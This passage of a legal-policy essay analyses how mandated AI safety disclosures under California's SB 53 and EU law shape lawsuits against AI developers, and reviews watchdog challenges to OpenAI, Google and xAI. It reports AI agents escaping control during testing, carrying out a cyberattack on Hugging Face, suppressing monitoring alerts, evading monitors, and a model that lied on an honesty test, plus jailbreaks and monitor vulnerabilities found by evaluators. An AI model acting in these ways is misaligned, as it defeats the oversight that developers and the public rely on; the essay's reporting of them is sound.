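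Private checks have found problems that no outsider working from a system card could have found. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents internally, and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic and OpenAI have also given British and American government testers non-public versions of their classifiers, the filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs. The testers found "universal jailbreaks", methods of defeating the safeguards across many requests, and the companies used the findings to strengthen the safeguards.

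These arrangements improve safety, but in each the developer chose to give the evaluator access. The developer can also set the scope of the evaluation and decline to invite the same people again, and the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored include no commitment against interfering with an evaluator's findings. Evaluators who have signed a confidentiality agreement may be unable to tell a court or a journalist what they found. At the workshop, Lama Ahmad of OpenAI said there is also no clear framework for deciding which outside evaluators to trust on which subjects.

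A regulator with legal powers of access can examine a model without the developer's invitation. Bowen and colleagues want governments to have a right of access to pre-mitigation models, and cite the Commission's powers under the EU's AI Act in support. This argument is therefore much stronger in Europe than in California, which gave its agencies no such power, or in Illinois, whose auditors will check only whether a developer complies with its own framework.

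Private checking can still help a public challenger if the evaluator publishes any of its findings. Suppose METR reports a serious weakness in a model and the developer's card for that model omits it. A watchdog group could then compare the two documents and argue that the card is misleading, without running any tests itself.

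## How disclosure changes the cost and odds of a lawsuit

A watchdog group that finds a serious weakness missing from a system card doesn't yet have a legal claim. A plaintiff has to connect the omission to a legal ground for suing, survive the developer's attempt to end the case early, and pay for the rest of the case. Published evaluations help most at the start, when the plaintiff has no access to the company's files.

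### From investigation to judgment

Before suing, a private plaintiff has to rely on what she can get without the company's cooperation, such as published documents, former employees, hired experts and her own tests of the model. A state attorney general can often compel answers before suing. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) describes one such demand, about cybersecurity incidents involving OpenAI's models. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the state says that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, more than it had disclosed publicly. A private plaintiff who relied on OpenAI's publications would not have known that figure.

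The plaintiff then files a complaint, and the defendant usually moves to dismiss it. The judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and decides whether they would support a legal claim. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the US Supreme Court required federal plaintiffs to plead enough facts to make their claim plausible. *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009) confirmed that this rule covers all federal civil cases and that judges need not accept conclusions stated without supporting facts. Plaintiffs who allege fraud must also state who made the statement, when and where they made it, and why it was false.

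Discovery, the stage at which each side can compel the other to hand over documents and testimony, usually comes after the motion to dismiss. A plaintiff therefore needs specific facts before getting access to the files that contain most of them. A judge can disregard a conclusion such as "The developer knew its model was dangerous." But if the developer published its evaluation results, anyone can plead facts such as "The developer reported on 3 March that the model broke into 12 of 40 test networks, and released it on 4 March without the safeguard its framework required."

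A lawsuit over a software company's allegedly exaggerated claims about its AI products failed because the investors who sued lacked specific facts. According to a law-firm alert on Mondaq, they brought the case in federal court in California and relied partly on former employees, who said the products did not match the company's public claims. The judge dismissed the case after the investors' third version of the complaint. The allegations were "too generic" because the investors had not identified a single AI feature that fell short or explained how. A published test result for a named feature might have provided that detail.

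This advantage has limits. Federal courts often let plaintiffs plead facts "on information and belief" when only the defendant could know them, as long as the rest of the complaint makes the inference reasonable. California's state courts, where the attorney general and several nonprofit groups sued AI developers in November 2026, don't apply *Twombly*, though their own early test, the demurrer, also requires plaintiffs to allege facts that would establish a claim if true. A plaintiff who bases a complaint on a system card also usually puts the whole card before the judge, including its caveats and its description of the safeguards.

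If the case survives, a detailed card also makes discovery more effective. It names the tests and the outside evaluators, so the plaintiff can ask for logs of a particular test, earlier drafts of its write-up, and any runs the developer left out. SB 53 also helps by requiring developers to keep redacted material for five years. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) quotes Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, as saying that discovery in California's suit could produce "a fuller accounting of what exactly happened". Myrow adds that this depends on the parties not settling before trial. Courts also commonly let companies keep discovery documents confidential, so the plaintiff's lawyers may learn much more than the public does.

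After discovery, either side can ask for summary judgment, which a judge grants if the evidence leaves no real factual dispute for a trial. The developer's published statements are generally admissible against it both at summary judgment and at trial. But by then the plaintiff also has internal emails and test logs, so the published statements matter less.

### When a lawsuit is worth bringing

A simple model shows how these effects combine. Let I be the cost of investigating, s the chance of surviving dismissal, w the chance of then winning, D what is at stake for the plaintiff, and L the cost of litigating after dismissal. The plaintiff always pays I. With probability s she goes on to pay L, and she then recovers D with probability w. The expected value of the suit is:

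V = s(wD − L) − I

The figures in this table are invented, and the amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Situation | I | s | w | D | L | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.4 | 10 | 1.6 | −0.04 |
| Disclosure | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.4 | 10 | 1.6 | 0.62 |
| Disclosure, but nothing to recover | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.4 | 0 | 1.6 | −0.58 |
| Disclosure that also proves the developer's care | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.2 | 10 | 1.6 | 0.02 |

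Without disclosure, V = 0.15 × (0.4 × 10 − 1.6) − 0.4 = −0.04, so the plaintiff should not sue. With disclosure, V = 0.3 × (0.4 × 10 − 1.6) − 0.1 = 0.62. Of the 0.66 increase, 0.30 comes from the cheaper investigation and 0.36 from the better odds of surviving dismissal.

If the plaintiff has nothing to recover, disclosure can't make the suit profitable. She would lose 0.58 if she saw it through, so a sensible plaintiff would never file. A statute can therefore require excellent disclosures and still produce no private lawsuits if neither it nor any other law gives anyone a remedy.

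In the last row, the report that helps the plaintiff start the case also makes the developer more likely to win, because a report showing that the developer found the danger, tested its safeguards and fixed the worst problems is good evidence of reasonable care. Halving the plaintiff's chance of winning removes nearly all of the benefit of disclosure.

Disclosure makes the most difference to claims of moderate value. If D were 100 instead of 10, the suit would be worth 5.36 without disclosure, so the plaintiff would sue anyway. The model leaves out settlement. A developer that loses its motion to dismiss may pay to avoid discovery, so the formula probably understates the value of a higher s. For an attorney general or a nonprofit, D has to include the value they place on a court order or a public finding, which is hard to put in dollars.

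### Negligence

A negligence plaintiff must show that the defendant owed her a duty of reasonable care, breached it, and caused her harm. A disclosed evaluation is most useful for showing that the developer knew of the danger. If a company reports that its model can break into computer networks unaided, it can't easily argue that nobody could have foreseen such a break-in. California makes this kind of argument against OpenAI. The attorney general's office calls the July 2026 attack on the AI platform Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models in a flawed environment despite knowing they were dangerous, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

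Other companies' disclosures can also help a plaintiff. If four developers report testing their models with safeguards removed and a fifth doesn't, the plaintiff can argue that the fifth fell short of customary care. Custom is only evidence, though. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for not carrying working radios even though most of the industry didn't carry them. Similarly, courts can treat a company's breach of its own rules as evidence of carelessness, but the breach doesn't settle the matter. That risk gives developers another reason to keep their frameworks vague.

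California plaintiffs can also try to invoke a presumption of negligence. Under the state's Evidence Code, a court presumes that a defendant was negligent if it violated a statute, the violation caused injury to a person or property, the statute was meant to prevent that kind of injury, and the plaintiff belongs to the group the statute protects. A victim of an AI-enabled attack could argue that a developer's breach of its own framework meets this test, because SB 53 requires compliance with the framework. The developer would reply that SB 53 is a transparency law. Both sides could cite the law's text, which is reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). It states an intent "to create more transparency" and adds that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks.

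Causation is often the hardest element to prove. A published score on a bioweapons test would do little to explain why a teenager harmed himself after talking to a chatbot, and most private injury suits so far concern harms of that kind. Tech Policy Press (2025) describes several that allege negligence, wrongful death and strict product liability, and OpenAI contests causation in one of them. In a case about a real bioweapon, the developer could still argue that the attacker would have succeeded without the model. An evaluation comparing people with and without access to the model would be the best published evidence on that point.

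### Product liability and failure to warn

Strict product liability lets an injured person recover for a defective product without proving the manufacturer was careless. American courts have not settled whether an AI model counts as a product or a service, or whether its output is protected speech. If a court accepts that the model is a product, the plaintiff will usually argue that the design was defective or that the company failed to warn users.

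Evaluations that compare a model with and without safeguards are particularly useful for a design defect claim. If a developer reports that an extra filter cut dangerous answers from 30% to 2%, but sells a version of the model without it, the plaintiff has the developer's own evidence that a safer design existed and worked. In California, a plaintiff who shows that the design caused her injury can require the manufacturer to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks.

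In a failure-to-warn claim, the plaintiff has to show that the manufacturer knew of the risk, or could have known of it given the science of the time, and didn't warn adequately. A system card that describes the risk can prove that the developer knew of it. The developer will argue that the same card was its warning. That argument is weak against an ordinary consumer, because few people read a long technical document before opening a chatbot. It is stronger against a business customer that employs security specialists and had the card before it signed the contract.

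### Public nuisance

A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with something the whole community shares, such as its health or safety. Public officials bring most of these cases because they don't have to prove that any particular person was harmed. In California, a private person can sue over a public nuisance only if it injured her differently from the rest of the public.

In a public nuisance case, the court weighs the gravity of the harm against the social value of the defendant's conduct. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports the state's claim that the potential harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the value of unsafe testing. The defendant's knowledge also matters. In 2017, a California appeals court upheld nuisance liability against companies that had promoted lead paint for use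 in homes while knowing it was hazardous. A published evaluation can show that an AI developer knew of a hazard, but not that it promoted one.

Plaintiffs can plead nuisance even if a developer has broken no disclosure law, so SB 53's mandate helps them only through the facts it brings out. The nuisance theory is also uncertain. In 2021, Oklahoma's supreme court refused to extend it to opioid marketing, partly because it found nuisance law a poor fit for harms from lawful products.

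### Consumer deception

Plaintiffs have to prove less about causation under laws against deceptive business practices, because the misleading statement is itself the wrong. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the federal law, and state attorneys general enforce the state versions. Attorneys general often combine these claims with others. For example, Florida's June 2026 complaint against OpenAI alleges deceptive practices along with negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance, according to PPC Land (2026).

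In a deception case, a disclosed evaluation can itself be the deceptive statement, if the developer reported a good result and left out a bad one. It can also be evidence that another statement was deceptive, such as an advertisement that promises strict controls when a technical report describes agents escaping them. California uses OpenAI's publications in the second way. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the attorney general's complaint calls the company's safety promises deceptive and cites OpenAI's own report that internally deployed agents could suppress monitoring alerts.

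Mandated disclosure also makes it harder for developers to defend a statement as puffery, which is praise so vague that no reasonable person would rely on it. Courts don't treat puffery as deceptive. "We take safety extremely seriously" is probably puffery, while "Outside experts tested the final model for six weeks" is a factual claim that evidence could disprove. A law that makes developers publish specific facts therefore gives plaintiffs more statements to sue over. But SB 53 allows short summaries, which can be nearly as vague as puffery.

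A private consumer usually also has to show that she relied on the statement. Most chatbot subscribers have never opened the system card, so claims based on advertising are likely to be easier for them to prove than claims based on evaluations.

### The Unfair Competition Law

California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits any business practice that is unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. A materially misleading system card could be fraudulent if it was likely to deceive members of the public, even if the developer did not intend to.

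Public prosecutors can seek up to $2,500 for each violation of this law. SB 53's maximum is $1 million, but penalties under this law can add up to more because a judge may count violations by the number of misleading communications. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 a violation. An attorney general might also prefer this law because SB 53's good-faith exception is written to limit only SB 53's ban on false statements.

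Under a 2004 California ballot measure, private plaintiffs can sue over an unfair practice only if they lost money or property because of it, so worrying that a model is dangerous isn't enough. The California Supreme Court held in *Kwikset v. Superior Court* (2011) that a customer who paid for a product because of a false claim can meet this test.

Advocacy groups have had a better route to court since *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023). The California Supreme Court held that an organisation loses money or property when it diverts staff time to counter a practice that threatens its mission, provided that it would otherwise have used the time for something else and did not spend it on the lawsuit. The nonprofit groups that sued five AI developers in November 2026 claim this kind of loss, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. A group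 that spent months analysing a misleading system card and warning its members about it could make the same argument, though the developer would reply that the group analyses system cards anyway.

A private plaintiff can win an injunction and restitution, which returns what the defendant took from her, but not damages. The California Supreme Court restated this rule in *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013). The law doesn't provide for attorney's fees either, although a separate California statute allows them when a case significantly benefits the public. D in the model is therefore small for most individuals, but an advocacy group might value an injunction much more highly.

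### Whether private plaintiffs can borrow SB 53

A plaintiff can often prove that a practice is "unlawful" by showing that it violates another statute. Lawyers call this borrowing. Only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, but borrowing might let private plaintiffs sue over violations of it.

*Rose* is the leading case for plaintiffs. In 1991 Congress passed a law that required banks to disclose account terms and let customers sue for damages, but it later repealed the right to sue. Customers of Bank of America then sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, using violations of the federal statute to show that the bank's practices were unlawful. The bank argued that Congress had ended private enforcement. The court disagreed, because the customers were enforcing California's own law, with its own limited remedies, and Congress had kept a clause that preserved consistent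 state laws. The court said that to prevent such a suit, another provision must "actually 'bar' the action or clearly permit the conduct".

Several features of SB 53 favour borrowing:

- The exclusive language is narrow. The Act provides that its civil penalty "shall be recovered in a civil action brought only by the Attorney General". A private plaintiff who wants an injunction isn't asking for the penalty.
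- The Act has a preservation clause of its own, under which its duties "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law". The Unfair Competition Law is existing law.
- California's legislature knows how to prohibit borrowing. The state's consumer privacy act provides that nothing in it may serve as the basis for a private right of action under any other law. SB 53 has no such sentence.
- The California Supreme Court has allowed borrowing from statutes that private people can't enforce. In *Stop Youth Addiction v. Lucky Stores* (1998), it let a private plaintiff borrow the criminal ban on selling cigarettes to minors.

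Developers have serious replies. The same court accepts that plaintiffs can't use the Unfair Competition Law to "plead around" a legislature's decision to bar private enforcement. Seyfarth's *California Supreme Court Decides Critical Private-Right-Of-Action Issues* (2013), a law firm's alert, interprets *Rose* and a companion case as prohibiting claims of unlawful conduct when the legislature specifically intended to preclude private suits. A developer would argue that SB 53 shows such an intent. The Act gives only employees an express right to sue, for retaliation, and assigns public enforcement to a single official.

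The preservation clause may also protect less than it seems to, because it covers only rights that already existed, and nobody had a right to a published safety framework before SB 53. Unlike that clause, the one in *Rose* governed how a federal statute affected state law, whereas SB 53 and the Unfair Competition Law are both California laws.

In the companion case, *Zhang v. Superior Court* (2013), Zhang sued her insurer for false advertising. The court had held in 1988 that private people can't sue under the state's insurance-practices statute, but ZwillGen, another law firm, explains that it let Zhang's case proceed even though the statute covered the same conduct. *California's ever-expanding Unfair Competition Law* (Boden, 2013) criticises both decisions for letting private plaintiffs sue over violations of statutes that themselves forbid private suits. But *Zhang* kept the rule that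 violating the insurance statute can't by itself support a private claim. If a court treated SB 53 like that statute, a plaintiff could still sue under general law over a deceptive system card, but not over a missing one.

The federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act raises a similar problem because generally only the government can enforce it. Yeary (2013), a lawyer writing for the drug industry's defenders, noted that courts had not clearly reconciled this rule with private claims that rely on the Act.

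The plaintiffs have the stronger textual argument, mainly because "only" applies to who may recover a penalty and the legislature wrote no broader bar. I think they could still lose, because a sceptical judge could reasonably rely on *Zhang* to rule against them.

Private plaintiffs might gain little from being able to base Unfair Competition Law claims on violations of SB 53. They can already challenge misleading statements under that law's ban on fraudulent practices. They would need SB 53 for violations that deceive nobody, such as a missing report or an open departure from a safety framework, but those are the violations where it is hardest to show that anyone lost money. The main beneficiary could be an advocacy group that wants a court to order a developer to publish what SB 53 requires.

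District attorneys and some city attorneys can also sue under the Unfair Competition Law, without having lost anything. If they based a claim on a violation of SB 53 and asked for $2,500 per violation, the developer would have a stronger objection than it has against private plaintiffs, because they would be seeking civil penalties, and only the attorney general can recover those under SB 53 itself.

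### Securities fraud and prospectus liability

Investors can sue under the federal securities laws if a company misled them, and the sums at stake are often large enough to pay for a long case. Under Rule 10b-5, the main anti-fraud provision, an investor must show that the company knowingly or recklessly made a false or misleading statement that mattered to investors, that she relied on it, and that it caused her loss. In 1995, Congress made these cases harder to start. The complaint must allege facts that create a strong inference that the company acted knowingly or recklessly, and discovery generally stops until the judge rules on the motion to dismiss.

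An evaluation that investors can read before suing is therefore more useful in their lawsuits than on almost any other route to challenging a developer. But it usually helps them show, at most, that a system card was wrong, and they must also show that executives knew. In the software case described on Mondaq, the judge held that neither the timing of executives' departures nor their access to information about core operations was enough to show knowledge. A dated internal test result that contradicted the public card would be much stronger evidence, but investors would normally need a whistleblower or a regulator to get it.

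Omissions are also hard to sue over. In *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that a half-truth can support this kind of claim but pure silence can't, even if another rule required the company to speak. A developer that published no transparency report would therefore violate SB 53 without necessarily defrauding its shareholders, while one that published only its favourable tests might do both.

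A public company is generally not liable for a statement about the future if it labels the statement as forward-looking and adds meaningful warnings about what could go wrong, or if the investor can't prove that the speaker knew it was false. In the software case, this defence covered the company's financial projections, while claims over remarks such as "we feel good about our ability to compete" failed because the remarks were puffery. An AI developer could use the defence for "we expect our safeguards to remain effective", but not for "we tested the safeguards and they held", which is about the past.

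A promise in a safety framework, such as "We will not release a model above this threshold", concerns the future, and breaking it isn't fraud if the company meant it at the time. A later statement that the company is complying with its framework concerns the present, so the law protects it much less.

A company that sells shares to the public faces much stricter rules under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933. It is liable if its registration statement, which includes the prospectus, contains a material misstatement or omits something the law required it to include. Investors don't have to prove that anyone knew about the misstatement or omission. The statutory protection for forward-looking statements doesn't apply to an initial public offering, although courts still consider whether the prospectus warned investors clearly. A developer would be highly vulnerable to such a claim if its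 prospectus described a safety risk as hypothetical after its own system card had reported it happening. Section 11 will matter only for developers that list their shares, and only investors who can trace their shares to the offering can sue under it.

Investors probably can't avoid these requirements by suing under the Unfair Competition Law. A California appeals court held in 2004 that the law doesn't cover securities transactions, and the court in *Rose* left open whether that holding was right.

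### Employees who report a violation

SB 53 lets employees sue over retaliation, which is the clearest right to sue that the Act gives anyone outside government. An employee can ask for attorney's fees and an early injunction, for example to get her job back while the case continues. The judge must consider whether the retaliation would frighten other employees into silence, and an appeal does not suspend the injunction.

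Lawyers disagree about whether an employee who loses her job for reporting a violation can recover damages. Regulatory Oversight (2025) describes the relief as limited to injunctions and attorney's fees, which matches the remedies the new section spells out. But the section also makes those remedies cumulative with those under all other California laws, so the more natural reading seems to be that she could add a claim for damages under the state's general whistleblower statute.

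The disclosure duties make it easier for a dismissed employee to sue. An employee who knew in 2024 that a system card omitted a bad result might have struggled to name the law that the omission broke. Since January 2026, she has been able to cite the ban on materially misleading statements. Her lawsuit would be about her dismissal, not the model's safety, but she already knows what happened inside the company, and her complaint can put some of it on the public record.

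### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

European claimants have traditionally had much less access to a defendant's documents than American claimants. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) narrows that gap for products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software as a product, and its recitals include AI systems. A model already on sale before that date stays under the old rules, though a substantial modification can bring it under the new ones.

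The claimant must still prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. The directive helps her in two ways.

Article 9 lets a claimant ask a court to order disclosure if she presents enough facts and evidence to support the plausibility of her claim. The court must then require the defendant to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal, as far as is necessary and proportionate, with protection for trade secrets. In principle, this could include the confidential model report that a developer sends to the AI Office, because the developer keeps a copy. A public system card could help a claimant show plausibility, much as it helps an American plaintiff survive a motion to dismiss.

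Second, Article 10 requires the court to presume that a product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose evidence as ordered, if the claimant shows that the product failed to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage she suffered, or if an obvious malfunction during reasonably foreseeable use caused the damage. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant needs to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the court must then presume it. The defendant can rebut each presumption.

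The rule about safety requirements could connect disclosure under the AI Act to liability, but courts have not decided whether the duty to evaluate a model and mitigate its risks is a mandatory safety requirement. A claimant would argue that it is. A developer would answer that the duty applies to companies and doesn't set a standard for the product.

In the model, the American system mainly helps a plaintiff who already has specific facts, because she can reach discovery. The directive also raises w, the chance of winning, because a developer that withholds evidence risks losing on the question of defect. A manufacturer escapes liability if the state of scientific knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Published evaluations can weaken this defence, because it is hard to argue when another laboratory has already published a test that found the defect.

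But the directive covers fewer harms than American law does. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and loss of data not used professionally. A company can't claim under it if an AI agent breaks into its network, and neither can a watchdog group that has suffered no injury. The directive doesn't provide for injunctions against unsafe models. The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, with rules on access to evidence about high-risk AI systems, but withdrew it in 2025.

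Member states have to write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. Germany's federal cabinet approved a bill to do this in December 2025. Member states can't weaken the disclosure duty or the presumptions, but their own procedural rules will determine how a claimant applies for documents and how courts protect secrets. They also have some choice over whether to allow manufacturers the scientific-knowledge defence. If a country misses the deadline, claimants there can't enforce the directive directly against a private company. They have to rely on existing national law, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can.

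## The challenges to AI developers so far and what each relied on

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies' safety commitments, was the first outsider to use SB 53 against a developer. In February 2026 and again in September, it accused OpenAI of breaking the law, going to the press rather than to court. Both accusations relied on comparing OpenAI's own documents with each other. By contrast, some of the bigger cases of 2026 followed a cyberattack that OpenAI's agents carried out in July, and others came from people who say ChatGPT harmed them or their families. All of these are allegations, and OpenAI disputes the main ones.

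### GPT-5.3-Codex and the misalignment safeguards

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in February 2026. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI wrote that this was the first launch it had treated as "High" for cybersecurity. OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, has two danger ratings, High and the more severe Critical. A model is High for cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. OpenAI wasn't sure that GPT-5.3-Codex could do this, but it applied the rating as a precaution because the model had passed the company's thresholds on all three of its cyber tests.

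In the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promises not to "deploy models that reach a High capability threshold" until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. Some safeguards stop customers from misusing a model, and others address misalignment, which here means a model that deceives its developer, hides what it can do or sabotages safety research. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that The Midas Project claimed that a High cyber rating required misalignment safeguards and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place.

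The system card supplied much of the evidence. OpenAI wrote in the card's introduction that the High rating was "activating the associated safeguards", and then described protections against misuse, "designed to impede and disrupt threat actors". According to Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, OpenAI also acknowledged on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. Gallagher works for the Midas Project, so this is the challenger's own account.

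OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with SB 53. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the extra safeguards apply only when high cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI told Nolan that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy on proxy tests or in the judgment of its internal experts.

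*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the forum LessWrong that predates the dispute, concluded that a High cyber rating triggers misalignment safeguards for "large-scale internal deployment", but added "probably". The post gives each side some support, because its author had no stake in the February argument and read the framework much as the Midas Project did, but wasn't certain. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the text didn't look ambiguous to him. Gallagher reports that two other close followers of OpenAI, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, agreed.

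OpenAI's position on autonomy is harder to defend. It rated the model High for cybersecurity because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached that level. But it admitted that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, and still relied on proxies to conclude that the safeguards weren't needed. The Midas Project also pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led the public benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

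The Midas Project seems to have the better reading of the framework, but the words "large-scale internal deployment" make a violation hard to prove. If those words set the condition, a violation would require OpenAI to have used the model widely inside the company without the safeguards, and selling it without them would not be enough. An outsider can read the system card on release day but can't see how OpenAI's staff use the model. California's Office of Emergency Services might know more, because it receives the confidential summaries of risk from internal use.

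If a court agreed with the Midas Project, OpenAI's honest belief in its own reading might not be a defence, because SB 53's good-faith exception covers false statements but not failures to comply with a framework. But OpenAI published its interpretation in the same safety report that announced the model. If a developer can decide what a commitment means on the day it must meet it, outsiders can't rely much on that commitment. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the episode "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is", since a company may choose its own plan and change it when necessary.

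### The missing risk tiers

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second safety framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI designates it as its "Frontier AI Framework" under SB 53 and also uses it as the public summary of the framework it keeps under the EU Code of Practice. The older Preparedness Framework remains in use. In its announcement, OpenAI called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks, and said the new framework applies the relevant parts to specific regulatory obligations.

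Since May, then, OpenAI's legal duty to follow its own framework has applied to the new document. That is probably why *Fortune* described the Preparedness Framework's commitments as legally binding in February and as voluntary in July. The change matters because the Preparedness Framework contains firmer promises, including one to halt development of a model that reaches the Critical level until OpenAI has worked out adequate safeguards. In the new document, OpenAI promises "appropriate" mitigations and says it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is above "acceptable" levels. SB 53's ban on misleading statements could still apply to what OpenAI says about the Preparedness Framework, but the attorney general would have to deal with the good-faith exception.

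The new framework covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. For loss of control, it defines three tiers:

- A Tier 1 model can reliably complete complex tasks with many steps, but deceives people only in narrow situations that strongly prompt it to.
- A Tier 2 model works at roughly the level of a human expert and can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its written reasoning.
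- A Tier 3 model outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring cannot reliably detect or rule out that it is evading human control.

In September the Midas Project said that OpenAI had released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without publishing any tiers. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the system cards had no sections matching the four categories and never mentioned the tiers. OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance. It added that the Preparedness Framework, under which it had evaluated the models, remains the basis of its approach. It said the new framework explains how its practices match regulatory requirements.

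The dispute turns on a few phrases in the framework.

| OpenAI's wording | Argument that it broke the framework | Argument that it did not |
|---|---|---|
| "We estimate systemic risks where appropriate and practicable using risk tiers" | OpenAI defined the tiers itself, so it must have thought it practicable to use them | OpenAI kept the right to decide when to use them |
| "we review the risk tiers for each systemic risk category" | The review is part of deciding whether any model is safe enough | A review need not end in a published number |
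| "We also publish details of these assessments in system cards or in other reporting" | The tier is the most basic detail of an assessment | "Details" need not include every detail |

OpenAI never explicitly promises to publish a model's tier, which weakens the simplest version of the allegation. The framework is also less specific than some of the reporting suggests. It has no numbered tiers for harmful manipulation, where OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory", and no list of mitigations for each tier. Forlini, however, writes that OpenAI committed to assigning a tier in each of the four categories and to taking different mitigations for each tier.

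The second gap weakens one of the Midas Project's complaints. According to Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*, a Romanian summary of the *Fortune* report, the group objects that nobody can tell from the published information whether Astra has the safeguards its loss-of-control tier requires. The complaint is accurate, but publishing the tier wouldn't resolve it, because OpenAI has never said which safeguards each tier requires.

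For cyberattacks, readers lose little when the tier is missing, because OpenAI's definition of Tier 2 largely repeats its definition of High, and Tier 3 closely matches Critical. OpenAI rated Astra Critical, so anyone who compares the two frameworks can work out that it belongs in Tier 3.

The allegation is strongest on loss of control, which, unlike the other risks, has no category in the Preparedness Framework. The contents list of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows roughly 50 pages on alignment and on how well people can monitor the model. They include tests of whether Astra can evade a monitor, and evaluations by Britain's AI Security Institute and by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. According to the Midas Project, OpenAI never said where this evidence placed Astra on the company's own scale. OpenAI can answer that it describes most of the loss-of-control tiers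 as exploratory.

Whether OpenAI broke the law probably depends on what it did privately. OpenAI says in its framework that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control. If it assigned Astra a tier but didn't publish the result, it may have followed the framework, and the question would be whether the system card adequately summarised the assessment's results, as SB 53 requires. If it decided that a tier wasn't "appropriate and practicable", a court could ask why. If it never made the assessment, it broke the framework and may also have made a false statement. The Midas Project can't tell which of these happened. An investigator could find out by asking for the model report, where OpenAI says it records the results. The EU's AI Office should already have one.

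This allegation is the clearest example so far of mandated disclosure enabling a challenge. OpenAI wrote the new framework to meet legal requirements, and without it there would have been no tiers that OpenAI could be accused of missing. But OpenAI also chose the words "where appropriate and practicable", which are now its best defence.

### Google and xAI

The Midas Project has used the same method on other developers. Gallagher describes an update that Google made on 12 February 2026 to Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 that spends longer on hard problems. The updated version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". When the Midas Project asked about new evaluations, Google said that Deep Think ran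 on the older model and that the existing evaluations applied. It later said that further safety tests had confirmed that the model was safe to launch.

A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had already been running on the new model. If she is right, users had a new frontier model for seven days without the report that SB 53 requires at release. But her evidence is a jump in a benchmark score and the timing of two launches, and Google has said otherwise. A company can raise a model's score considerably by letting it work longer on each question, so the score alone doesn't show that Google had switched models.

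In August 2025, before SB 53 took effect, xAI published a framework that ruled out deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI replied that the threshold didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher answers that losing control of a model is, if anything, more of a danger when it acts on its own, as coding agents do.

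A reader needs no expertise to see that 71.9 is more than 50, so xAI could only argue that the rule didn't cover this model. OpenAI had much more room to dispute what its commitments meant. A developer that followed these disputes would have good reason to leave numbers out of its next framework.

### Whether anyone has enforced SB 53

Public reports up to December 2026 don't describe any penalty or lawsuit brought directly under SB 53. When Nolan asked about the first allegation, the California attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but couldn't comment on investigations, even to confirm or deny them. The office may therefore have investigated either allegation without disclosing it.

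The Midas Project can do little to force a decision, because only the attorney general can seek the Act's penalties. But it got OpenAI to publicly state its interpretation of the Preparedness Framework, and other critics can now hold the company to that interpretation. It got less in September, when OpenAI said that it was confident in its compliance and described how its two frameworks relate, but did not explain why the tiers were missing.

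### The Hugging Face attack

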